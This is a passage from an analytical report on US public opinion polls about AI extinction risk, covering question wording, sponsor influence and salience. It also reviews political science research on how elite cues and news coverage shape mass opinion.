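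Elsey and Moss also found that people's answers to different questions were partly consistent. People who thought extinction by AI within 50 years more likely were more supportive of a pause in AI research, even among people of similar age, education, income and party. Those who expected more harm than good from AI worried about it more in daily life, and this expectation predicted worry better than their estimate of extinction risk did. Elsey and Moss suggest that lost jobs and similar harms are easier to imagine than extinction, or that the question about good and harm measures how people feel about AI overall.

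The second suggestion seems to fit the other polls best. Many people probably had a real but general unease about AI before YouGov contacted them, and turned it into an answer about extinction when they saw the question. Elsey and Moss wrote of their own poll that more work was needed to be sure that such questions drew out meaningful attitudes "rather than pseudo-opinions", and they had begun a study of how people thought about the subject in their own words.

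### Does it matter who paid?

A client can change a poll's results without interfering with the sample, by choosing the questions, the possible answers and the figures to publicise. YouGov did the fieldwork for the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll and also ran polls of its own, so the differences between them are unlikely to come from one company being better at finding respondents.

The institute (AIPI) stated its purpose openly in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, which announced the results of a September poll of 1,118 voters. It said that the AI world lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that AIPI would fill that gap and use what Americans felt about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

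The institute's best-known extinction figure, 76% of voters concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race, is 30 points above the 46% in YouGov's own poll of 3 April. Much of that gap may come from the answer options. YouGov let people say that they were "not very concerned", and 23% did. The institute's options went straight from "somewhat" to "not at all", so people who were only slightly worried had to choose between those two. If everyone who chose "not very concerned" had moved up to "somewhat", YouGov would have found 69%. Probably not all of them would have, and the institute also asked about a "threat" and polled only voters, but the missing option could still account for most of the difference.

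The same thing happened when the institute asked about the speed of AI development. According to AI Impacts, 72% of its voters wanted to slow development down and 12% wanted to speed it up. The polling firm Public First also let people say that AI should continue at around the same pace, and 39% chose that answer, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. Both polls found far more people in favour of slowing down than of speeding up, but only the institute's poll, which lacked the middle option, found a majority for slowing down.

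On policy, however, the institute's figures were not generally higher than other pollsters'. It found 49% support for "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", against 58% for a six-month pause in one of YouGov's own polls. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56% of voters in the July poll would support a federal agency to regulate AI, with 14% opposed and 30% unsure. Monmouth had found 55% support for such an agency in January, and Elsey and Moss 70% in April. The institute's support for a pause was probably lower because a legally enforced pause is a tougher proposal than a voluntary one. Still, an organisation determined to inflate every figure could have asked about a milder policy.

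The sponsor's influence seems to have been strongest in the questions about fear and speed, and in how the results were presented. The Hill disclosed who had commissioned the poll, but it repeated the institute's description of the 76% as voters who thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, so its readers had no way to know that the question had been about concern.

The institute was more open about another weakness, conceding in September that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics" because the technology's effects had so far been moderate. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues, and pollsters can't measure it by asking people how worried they are about AI.

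### Answers without a prompt

The share of people who mention AI falls quickly as a poll gives them more freedom to mention something else. YouGov found 46% concerned when it asked about AI by name. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov surveyed 1,128 American adult citizens in August 2025 and asked them to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% picked robots or AI, far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and a religious apocalypse (12%). In 2023, Elsey and Moss allowed only one choice, and 4% chose AI.

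The change of format lowered the figure for an alien invasion much more than the figure for AI. In April 2023, 25% were concerned about an alien invasion, but only 2% picked it from the 2025 list, compared with 3% for a zombie apocalypse. The AI figure fell to about a third of its original level, and the alien figure to about a twelfth. Though the polls were more than two years apart, this suggests that concern about AI did not come only from respondents' readiness to go along with a pollster's suggestion.

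The limit of three choices can't be the main reason people left AI out in 2025. The percentages for all the causes add up to 208, and 10% of people answered "don't know", so those who did choose picked about 2.3 causes on average. Many had a choice to spare and did not use it on AI.

Asking people to choose from a list of disasters shows little about how much AI matters to them politically, compared with issues such as prices and hospitals. The American magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about both extinction risk and their political priorities between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue.

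Only about 2% of voters, therefore, both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. About 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), as did about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73), which is practically the same given the rounding. So most voters who put AI in their top two did not think it would kill everyone, and were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

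"Don't care" in the headline is too strong. A voter can care about ten issues but name only two, and someone who thinks AI will end humanity in a century may sensibly put this year's rent first. But few people would probably rank AI this low if they expected it to kill their own children. Jain, who runs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

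Gallup's question about national problems prompts respondents the least. Every month Gallup telephones about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans, asks them to name the most important problem facing the country without offering any options, and then sorts the answers into categories. AI would fall under "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2023) shows this category below half a per cent in every month from September 2022 to April 2023. In April, when YouGov found 46% concerned, about two of Gallup's 1,013 respondents named it. Gallup's *December Wave 1* (2023) shows it still below half a per cent in every month from June to December, after the CAIS statement and the Senate hearing. In September 2026, only 1% named technology, while 30% named the government or poor leadership, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

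Fears of extinction generally do badly on this question, so the result doesn't prove that the concern was empty. In April 2023, two-thirds of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, yet less than 0.5% named war as the country's most important problem that month, and only 1% named the situation with Russia. Similarly, 52% were concerned that climate change would end the human race, but only 1% named climate change or the environment as the most important problem. People seem to separate such worries from the problems they expect a government to deal with this year.

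A single event can change how much an issue matters to the public. Jain compared AI with abortion. He said polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. In a smaller example, the share of Americans naming guns as the most important problem in Gallup's polls rose from 1% in March 2023 to 7% in April, after a shooter killed six people at a school in Nashville on 27 March. The pause letter came out the same week as the shooting, but the share naming technology stayed below half a per cent.

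## Were people already worried before 2023?

In a Monmouth University telephone poll in spring 2015, 44% of Americans said they were worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. This is the most useful early result because Monmouth asked a new sample the same question in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and about seven weeks before the pause letter. Any change between the two polls therefore came before the warnings of spring 2023.

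### One question, asked twice

Monmouth University (2023) asked people how worried they were that AI could "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" and published the results beside earlier answers to the same question.

| Answer | 30 March–2 April 2015 (1,005 adults) | 26–30 January 2023 (805 adults) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% | +9 |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% | +2 |
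| Not too worried | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% | −11 |
| Don't know | 1% | 0% | −1 |

The share of Americans who were worried grew from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023, so four-fifths of the 2023 level already existed in 2015. The other 11 points were added at some time in between. The "very worried" group grew, and the "not at all worried" group shrank. It is more plausible that similar numbers of people moved up one step at each point on the scale than that about one American in ten jumped from no worry to a great deal of it.

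Both were probability samples, so the usual margin of error applies. Monmouth gave 5.7 points for 2023, which allows for weighting, and 3.1 for 2015, which does not. If weighting cost as much precision in 2015 as it did in 2023, the earlier margin was really about 5.1. For the difference between two independent samples, the margin is

√(5.7² + 5.1²) ≈ 7.6

The true rise was therefore probably between 3 and 19 points. Worry almost certainly grew, but the two samples are too small to measure the increase precisely.

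The two polls match in wording, answer options and the use of live interviewers, but not in the questions that came before. In 2023 the interviewers had just asked about ChatGPT, news articles written by AI, students cheating with chatbots, and whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Comparing AI with drugs that need official approval may make it sound dangerous, so the order of the questions could account for some of the 11-point difference.

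Monmouth's other results give some reason to suspect this. General opinion of AI hardly changed between the 2015 and 2023 polls. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, the share expecting it to hurt jobs and the economy from 72% to 73%, and the share expecting it to hurt quality of life from 54% to 56%. In 2023, Monmouth asked these three questions before the ones about ChatGPT, and asked the question about the human race after them. But it also asked about particular uses of AI after the ChatGPT questions, and most of those answers were stable too. For example, 65% thought robotic nurses were a bad idea in 2015, and 64% did in 2023. Opposition to armed drones that choose their own targets did rise, from 54% to 63%.

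If the order of the questions did not matter much, Monmouth's results count against the idea that people simply turn a general unease about AI into an answer about extinction, because the unease stayed level while worry about human survival grew. The unease is also much older than ChatGPT. When the firm Cambridge Reports asked about harm and good in 1987, 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, almost the same share as in 2015 and 2023. The share expecting more good fell from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015 and 9% in 2023.

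Monmouth's 55% is hard to compare with the polls of April 2023. YouGov's figure was lower, at 46%, but it asked about the end of the human race, which is harder to worry about than a threat that could "eventually" arise, so the gap doesn't mean that worry fell when the pause letter came out. The closest match in wording is Morning Consult's question about an "existential threat", which 63% were concerned about. That is 8 points more than Monmouth found, but Morning Consult used an opt-in panel and had first asked a question that mentioned Musk's support for a pause. Even if the events of February to April had caused all 8 points, they would have added far less worry than already existed in 2015.

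### What other pollsters found before the pause letter

Other organisations asked about dangerous AI in these years, each with its own wording. *High-level machine intelligence*, published by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford), gives results from a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed and YouGov carried out. KREM, a Washington state television station, reported a poll by the political analyst Scott Rasmussen. Pew Research Center (2022) published the wording of its question about concern and excitement. Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was a poll for the Stevens Institute of Technology. The results for Morning Consult and for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, come from AI Impacts.

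| Date | Pollster | Sample | Question | Result | Comparable with the 2023 polls on extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | YouGov | Americans | Whether AI would lead to the end of humanity | 27% probably would, 50% probably would not | No: asked what people expected, not what worried them |
| 2017 | Morning Consult | 2,200 adults | AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% agree, 31% disagree | No: a statement to agree or disagree with |
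| 2018 | Brookings | 1,535 responses | Whether AI is a threat to humans | 32% threat, 24% no threat | No: the threat could be to jobs |
| 2018 | GovAI | 2,000 adults | Expected effect on humanity of machines that can do almost any job | 34% harmful, including 12% "extremely bad" | No: one expected outcome for each person |
| April 2019 | Scott Rasmussen | 1,004 registered voters | Whether AI is a threat to the human race | 57% threat (16% very serious) | Roughly, with other questions about a "threat" |
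| September 2021 | Morning Consult | 2,200 adults | Concern about AI becoming uncontrollable | 67% concerned | No: losing control is not extinction |
| November 2021 | Pew | 10,260 adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 37% more concerned, 18% more excited, 45% equally both | No: about daily life |

The results range from 12% to 67%, about as widely as in 2023 and for much the same reasons. In 2017, half of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's *greatest* existential threat. Six years later, when Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, only 4% chose AI. So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds. Many of those who agreed in 2017 probably did so because the statement sounded reasonable, without ever having ranked AI against nuclear war.

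Zhang and Dafoe came closest to asking what people expected to happen. They asked people to suppose that someone developed "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and to say what its overall effect on humanity would be in the long run. Five per cent chose "extremely good" and 21% "on balance good", while 21% expected a neutral effect, 22% expected one that was bad on balance, and 18% didn't know. The remaining 12% chose the worst answer, which mentioned possible human extinction, but some of them may have been thinking of a lesser catastrophe.

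So in 2018, at most about one American in eight thought extinction was the most likely result of such machines. This does not contradict Monmouth's 44%, because people can worry about an outcome they don't expect. Two polls taken about four months apart show the same difference. In YouGov's December 2014 poll, 27% thought AI would probably end humanity, while in Monmouth's first poll, 44% worried that it might threaten humanity.

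The typical respondent in the GovAI survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence arriving by 2028 at 54%, so the public's calm did not come from thinking such machines were far off. AI researchers, in a 2016 survey with a stricter definition, gave it an even chance by 2061. On average, they put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 9%. This cannot be compared with the public's 12%, which is a share of people rather than an average of probabilities.

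Some surveys found Americans fairly positive about AI. In 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 people by post. According to AI Impacts, 79% said AI was having a positive effect on their lives, although 73% expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. Northeastern used the results to argue for retraining workers. Neither the published findings nor *As Machines Continue to Improve, So Must We*, Gallup's brief advertising the report, deals with human survival. In 2015 only 11% had told Monmouth that AI would do more good than harm. The results probably differed because Monmouth had introduced AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", while Gallup had asked about AI's effects on people's lives at the time.

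Pew's question also described AI fairly tamely, as programs that learn human tasks such as "recognizing speech or pictures". The question is useful because Pew repeated it. In December 2022, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited, nearly the same as the 37% a year earlier. This general concern reached 52% in the summer of 2023, so most of the growth came after the warnings had begun, unlike in Monmouth's series.

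Public First finished a poll around 19 March 2023, just before the pause letter came out. In it, 56% were worried about AI as a danger over the next 50 years, close to Monmouth's 55% in January. The questions differ, but together the polls make it unlikely that the letter created the fear.

### Did people expect machines to overtake them?

People presumably have to believe that machines could become smarter than humans before they worry about machines taking over. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, 47% of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that computers would eventually become more intelligent than people, and another 15% thought they already were, for a total of 62% (YouGov's *Emerging Technology*, 2022). The poll of 20,810 people on 3 April 2023 asked almost the same question about "artificial intelligence" instead of "computers". The total was 63%, with 57%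 thinking it likely and 6% thinking it had already happened (YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will*, 2023).

The totals are nearly identical, and the shift between the two answers probably comes from the change of word, since computers have long been better than people at arithmetic. Belief that machines could surpass us was already widespread before ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter, and those events seem to have added little to it. YouGov used "computers" again later in April 2023, and 27% said they were already more intelligent than people. That figure isn't comparable to the 15% of a year earlier, because the new question asked when computers would become more intelligent.

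Two other questions in that survey do allow a fair comparison, because YouGov had asked them in the same words in April 2022. In YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), 41% had heard a lot about AI, up from 27% a year earlier, before the chatbots and the pause letter. Among people who had heard of AI, the share who thought it would be good for society fell from 43% to 37%, and the share who thought it would be bad rose from 30% to 33%. With about 1,000 people in each poll, the fall is only just larger than chance would explain, and the rise could be due to chance.

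Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) lists two YouGov surveys, each repeated twice a year, among the few that allow comparisons over time. One is about automation at work. In the other, which began in January 2021, YouGov asks roughly 1,000 adults whether robots have already overtaken human intelligence, will be able to in the future, or never will (Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026)). YouGov ran it five times before the pause letter, the last time in early January 2023. The fixed wording makes the results comparable, but the question doesn't cover danger, and people who expect robots to surpass human intelligence may be looking forward to it.

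### Where did the early worry come from?

The 44% in 2015 came after some prominent warnings about AI. In October 2014 Musk had called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". YouGov polled Americans that month to find out whether they agreed with him (YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*). Monmouth began its interviews about four months later. The 2015 figure can therefore serve as a baseline for 2023, but it doesn't show what Americans thought before any elite had warned them.

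Nobody seems to have asked a comparable question before Hawking and Musk spoke, so their influence can't be measured directly. Monmouth's 2015 results allow an indirect test. If the warnings had caused the worry, people who followed AI news should have been more worried than those who didn't. But worry was about as common among the 12% who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI (44%) as among those who had heard a little (42%) and the 35% who had heard nothing at all (47%).

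This also bears on the rise up to 2023. By January of that year, the share who had heard a lot had almost tripled to 35%, while the share who had heard nothing had fallen to 13%. If each group had stayed as worried as it was in 2015, the total in 2023 would have been

(0.35 × 44) + (0.52 × 42) + (0.13 × 47) ≈ 43%

That is slightly below the 2015 figure. Hearing more about AI was not in itself linked to more worry, so the shift from having heard "nothing" to having heard "a lot" can't explain the 11-point rise. In 2023, Monmouth again found similar levels of worry among people who had heard a lot and people who had heard little, so worry must have grown in both groups.

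The test has two weaknesses. Someone who had seen a headline about Hawking could still have told an interviewer they had heard nothing about recent *developments*. Differences in education may also hide an effect of the news. In 2015, graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to have heard a lot about AI (21% against 8%) and much less likely to be worried (28% against 54%). Among people with the same education, those who had heard more could have been more worried, but Monmouth did not publish that breakdown.

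Even so, scientists and newspapers don't seem to explain the pattern by education. Worry was highest among people with less schooling and those who relied least on technology. Among people who did not rely on technology at all, 56% were worried, compared with 36% of those who relied on it a great deal. People seem to have been more afraid of machines that were unfamiliar to them. Hawking and Musk may have influenced pollsters more than the public, since YouGov asked about the end of humanity because of what Hawking had said.

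Polls from this period gave conflicting results on age, as those of 2023 did. YouGov found that 38% of under-30s but only 17% of over-65s thought AI would probably end humanity. Monmouth found slightly more worry among people of 55 and over (49%) than among those under 35 (42%). In January 2023 the gap was wider, at 61% against 46%. Monmouth wrote that concern "decreases with age", but its own numbers show it rising. The wording differed here too, since YouGov asked about the end of humanity and Monmouth about a threat.

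Films are the most obvious source of the worry other than scientists. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) tested their influence with a probability sample of 1,936 American adults, who were asked in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Nearly half gave a neutral answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% described something dangerous or out of control, 9% described progress, and 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 56 people, or about 3%, thought first of the end of the world or a machine takeover, and 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the film's defence system that tries to exterminate humanity. When Monmouth had asked directly five years earlier, 44% said they were worried. Most people who worried about extinction in this period presumably did not have it in mind until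 an interviewer mentioned it.

The researchers also looked at 114 news stories about AI from the same months, of which 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. The public leaned the other way, so people can't have simply copied the balance of the coverage. Brewer and colleagues suggest that people also drew on popular culture and their own reasoning.

The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn to see which habits went with changes of opinion, measuring support for developing AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Because they had each person's earlier answer, they could see whose opinion had changed, which a single poll can't show. People who followed technology news almost every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than those who seldom did. Watching science fiction made no difference by itself, and neither did talking about technology with friends and family.

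In combination, however, science fiction and conversation did seem to matter. Among people who watched a lot of science fiction, those who often talked about technology had a predicted score of 1.77 in the autumn, against 2.65 for those who never did. Among people who did not watch it, talking made almost no difference (2.48 against 2.59). Brewer and colleagues think that frightening films may give people more to talk about than friendly ones, and that the talk then strengthens their opposition. By contrast, science fiction fans who followed technology news were more supportive than news followers who did not watch science fiction (2.89 against 2.30). The researchers attribute this to mostly positive coverage, which may have made fiction's friendly robots more believable and its killer robots less so.

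These combined effects were small, raising the share of the variation in people's later opinions that the model explained from 48.5% to 49.3%. Low support for AI also does not necessarily reflect worry about extinction, since someone can oppose AI because of jobs or surveillance. And people choose what they watch and read, so those who already like technology may both follow the news about it and warm to AI. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers avoids the problem of people choosing what they read. Volunteers who read about AI as a danger alongside pictures of menacing film robots supported it least, and those who read about progress alongside pictures of helpful robots supported it most.

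The finding that watching science fiction had no effect by itself is weaker evidence than it looks that films didn't make people worry. The researchers compared people who often watch science fiction with people who seldom do, but almost every American knows the story of the machine that turns on its makers, including people who have never seen the films. If the story raised everybody's worry by the same amount, the comparison would show no effect. It can detect only the effect of watching more science fiction, not how worried Americans would have been without films like *The Terminator*.

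Trust in scientists mattered more than films. People inclined to defer to scientific authority were clearly more supportive of AI in March 2020, and they became more supportive still by the autumn, even allowing for education, income and party. Most coverage of AI was favourable at the time. The same people would have been the most likely to listen three years later, when scientists such as Hinton and Bengio began to warn against AI.

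## How do publics take their views from leaders and the news?

Most people know little about most public questions. John Zaller, of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed political science's most influential model of how they form opinions anyway, the receive-accept-sample model, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. They receive some of the messages that politicians, experts and journalists send out, accept some of those, and answer a survey question from whatever comes to mind at the time.

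### Receiving and accepting

Whether people receive a message depends mainly on their political awareness, which Zaller measured with questions about political facts. A senator's speech will probably reach someone who follows politics closely but not someone who never watches the news.

Whether people accept a message depends on their predispositions, the values and loyalties they already have. They tend to resist arguments that clash with these, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, as the university handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains. A loyal Republican who pays little attention to politics may agree with a Democratic argument because he doesn't know where it came from. An elite cue, such as the name of the senator who made the argument, gives him that information.

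A message changes someone's opinion only if that person both receives and accepts it, so

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

The table works this out for three groups of people who don't yet agree with a message. All the numbers are invented.

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it if all leaders agree | Chance of change | Chance of accepting it if it comes from the other party | Chance of change |
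|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 9% |

When leaders mostly agree with one another, people have no cue to resist their message. People at every level of awareness are likely to accept it if they hear it, so those who are more aware are more likely to change their views. When the message comes from the other party, moderately aware people change their views most, because the most aware hear it but reject it, and the least aware would accept it but seldom hear it.

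In a two-sided message flow, people hear both parties' messages. Suppose party A's leaders support a proposal and party B's oppose it equally loudly, and half of each party's voters supported it beforehand. Among highly aware A voters, 72% of opponents switch to support (a gain of 36 points) and 9% of supporters switch to opposition (a loss of 4.5 points), so support rises from 50% to 81.5%. Among highly aware B voters, it falls to 18.5%. In the middle group, support ends at 57.5% among A voters and 42.5% among B voters, and in the least aware group it stays at 50% for both. If A and B have equally many voters at each level of awareness, total support is 50% both before and after, so a poll that reported only the total would show no change.

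In the summer of 1971, President Nixon went on television to impose wage and price controls, which he had previously opposed, and commentators across the political spectrum welcomed the decision. A Columbia University survey of political activists happened to be under way, so researchers could observe the effect of this one-sided flow of opinion. Zaller (1992) reports in *The mainstream and polarization effects* that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while support among Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, hardly changed. Gallup's polls before and after the speech showed a rise of only about 10 points among the public as a whole.

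Attentive people moved more than inattentive ones, as the model predicts. But the two groups differed in party as well as awareness. The activists who moved were Republicans following their own president, while the wider public included many Democrats who presumably needed no persuading.

The Vietnam War gives better evidence because, between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller argues in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), his reassessment of the book after twenty years, that this is hard to explain if people were reasoning their way to a view. The message in favour of the war was loud enough to reach people who followed the news only moderately, while the newer message against it was faint and mainly reached the most attentive.

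The messages people get from leaders and the news seldom stay one-sided for long. Zaller notes in *Two-sided information flows* that some Republican senators defended President Reagan even during the Iran–Contra scandal, over his administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Any consensus among leaders about a new danger may therefore be temporary, and the pattern of public opinion should change when that consensus ends.

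### Answering from what comes to mind

The last step of the model explains why survey answers are so unstable. Zaller and Feldman (1992) used interviews in which the same people answered the same questions six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had taken this kind of instability as a sign that many people had no opinion, but Zaller thought most people had many, partly conflicting opinions.

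The basic unit of Zaller's theory is the "consideration", which *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* defines as any reason that might lead someone to decide an issue one way or the other. People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind most easily, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Imagine someone with ten considerations about AI, six worrying and four reassuring. She once saw *The Terminator*, and a chatbot recently wrote her a very good letter to her landlord. If she answers from a single consideration picked at random, she will say that she is worried 60% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer in two separate interviews is

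0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

or hardly better than tossing a coin, though her views have not changed in between. Now suppose she hears two warnings and accepts both. She has eight worrying considerations out of twelve, and the chance that she says she is worried rises to 67%. If everyone were like her, the share of worried people in a poll would go up by seven points without anyone having had a change of heart. This is how Zaller's chapter *Basic processes of “attitude change”* describes a change in opinion, as a shift in the balance of considerations.

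Considerations that people have thought about recently come to mind more easily. Order effects therefore fit the model well, because a question that quotes the pause letter reminds people of the letter's warning just before the next question. By the same reasoning, a warning can lose much of its effect on polls within weeks, even if nobody has rejected it, because other considerations have become fresher. An unstable answer about human extinction can still rest on reasons, as it does for the person in the example, whose ten reasons point in different directions.

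### What to think and what to think about

When newspapers and broadcasters report a lot about a subject, their audience also comes to see it as more important, an effect called agenda-setting. Unlike cue-taking, agenda-setting can occur without changing which side people are on. After a month of stories about crime, a person may rank crime above prices and still hold the same opinion about prison sentences.

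Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea of agenda-setting in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared their answers with the news coverage available to them. The correlation between the two was about 0.97, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The study could not show whether the coverage shaped voters' concerns or followed them, since editors also write about what worries their readers.

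For *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed people television newscasts that the researchers had edited. Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem came to regard it as more important. Because the researchers chose the stories, the effect can't be a result of coverage following public concern.

People differ in how much they respond to the news agenda. MacKuen's *Exposure to Information, Belief Integration, and Individual Responsiveness to Agenda Change* (1984) found, in American data from 1964 to 1980, that people with more education and more interest in politics responded more. It also tested whether involvement makes people both more exposed to the news and harder to influence, much as in Zaller's model, but the results were only suggestive. Direct experience also seems to matter. *Who Gets to Come In?* (Bin Afzal and Omosun, 2025) describes a study of Germany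 in which concern about immigration rose when the media discussed it prominently, but less so among people living in areas with more immigrants.

If experience weakens the influence of news, news should strongly influence views on extinction, which nobody has experienced. Yet hardly anyone named technology when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem in 2023, so agenda-setting did not bring AI anywhere near the top of the public's list. It may still have made people think about AI more often, but a question about the most important problem would not show that.

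Researchers found little evidence of media influence for much of the twentieth century. In *Messages received* (1993), Larry Bartels called this "one of the most notable embarrassments of modern social science" and attributed it partly to poor measurement. People are bad at reporting how much news they see, and these errors make heavy and light users look more alike than they are. After correcting for the errors, Bartels found that people's existing opinions were much more stable than they had seemed. The information people got from the media would have to be about three times as distinctive as researchers had generally supposed to explain the changes that did occur.

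Monmouth found that people who had heard more about AI were not more worried, but it measured exposure with a single self-reported answer, which could easily have hidden a modest effect of the news.

### When people follow leaders

Supporters of a party usually agree with its policies, but they may have chosen the party for those policies rather than copied its views. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist at Berkeley, separated these possibilities with panel studies, in which researchers interview the same people more than once. This let him check which came first, the policy opinion or the choice of candidate.

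In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign tended to stay with the candidate they already preferred and adopt his position. They chose candidates on other grounds, mainly performance in office, according to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a press report on the book.

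Zaller calls this "perhaps the most ironclad evidence to date" that presidents and candidates can lead their supporters on major issues. He also finds it troubling, because Lenz showed that people gave their newly adopted opinions little weight when they voted. If opinions borrowed from a leader are mostly lip service, they can be common in polls and still have few political consequences. Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, so people may give these opinions more weight later. But a similar gap exists for AI. In The Argument's 2026 poll, most of the voters who expected AI to cause extinction did not rank it among their top issues.

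Concern about the budget deficit is an example of cue-taking. In December 2007, under a Republican president who was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it very important. Four years later, under a Democratic president who was also running a deficit, Republicans were more likely to say so. Michael Tesler, who gave Zaller this comparison, found the widest gaps among the best-informed people, who heard most clearly what their side was saying. Party can therefore affect even how important people consider an issue.

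Adam Berinsky came to a similar conclusion about war in *In Time of War* (2009). He found that party leaders' positions largely explained public support for American wars from the Second World War to Iraq better than the number of casualties did. In experiments, Levendusky (2009) found that clearer differences between the parties cause ordinary voters to adopt more consistent views, but the effect was small.

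Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa reviewed the research on cues in 2002. According to Bin Afzal and Omosun's summary, they concluded that cues are more likely to be effective when people think the leader shares their beliefs, when the issue is complex, or when people know little about it or are not much involved in it. They added that it was still unclear how much people use cues and how well cues make up for a lack of knowledge. Extinction by AI is complex and unfamiliar, but few Americans in 2023 probably knew what Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio believed about anything else, so they had little reason to think either man shared their beliefs.

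The effect of a cue also depends on the issue. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders ran survey experiments on a range of foreign-policy issues, whereas most earlier work had looked at one issue at a time, often a war. They argue that if the public has not yet divided by party on an issue, a cue works mostly as information and can move supporters of both parties in the same direction. Once people have split, they care more about which side the cue comes from.

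The closest parallel to AI is probably climate change, another danger that scientists raised and most people cannot observe for themselves. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of how threatened Americans felt by climate change between 2002 and 2010, then tested what made the index rise and fall. The largest effects came from the state of the economy and from elite cues, measured largely by what members of Congress said and how they voted. News coverage also mattered, but it depended heavily on both. Extreme weather had no effect on the national index, and publishing scientific information for the public had very little.

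The nine years of quarterly data give only about 36 observations, which makes it hard to separate causes that move together. Politicians may also speak more about the climate when voters already care. Still, concern about climate change seems to have followed politicians more than scientists, which is a reason not to assume that scientists can alarm the public by themselves.

### When they don't

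Some opinions are too firm for leaders to shape. Zaller's 2012 essay gives abortion as an example, drawing on work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels. From 1982 to 1997, people's opinions on abortion were almost as stable as their party loyalty (the correlations between the two dates were 0.59 for abortion and 0.63 for party). Only nine of 935 people had no opinion on abortion in 1982. When the parties took opposite positions on the issue, some voters changed their minds and others changed parties. Women, who on average knew and cared more about abortion, were more likely than men to change parties.

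Many Americans were unsure about extinction by AI in 2023, and few can have held an opinion strong enough to make them resist a leader's view. Their general unease about machines was decades old, so it may have been harder for leaders to change.

Leaders also follow the public, and they often act on what they think voters will feel later, which Zaller calls latent opinion. In 1963, President Kennedy privately thought the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but he believed voters would throw him out if he let it fall to the communists. Polls at the time showed no deep public commitment to preventing that. The leaders' united message on Vietnam therefore came partly from their guess about the public. In such cases, a poll showing that voters agree with their leaders makes the leaders look more influential than they are.

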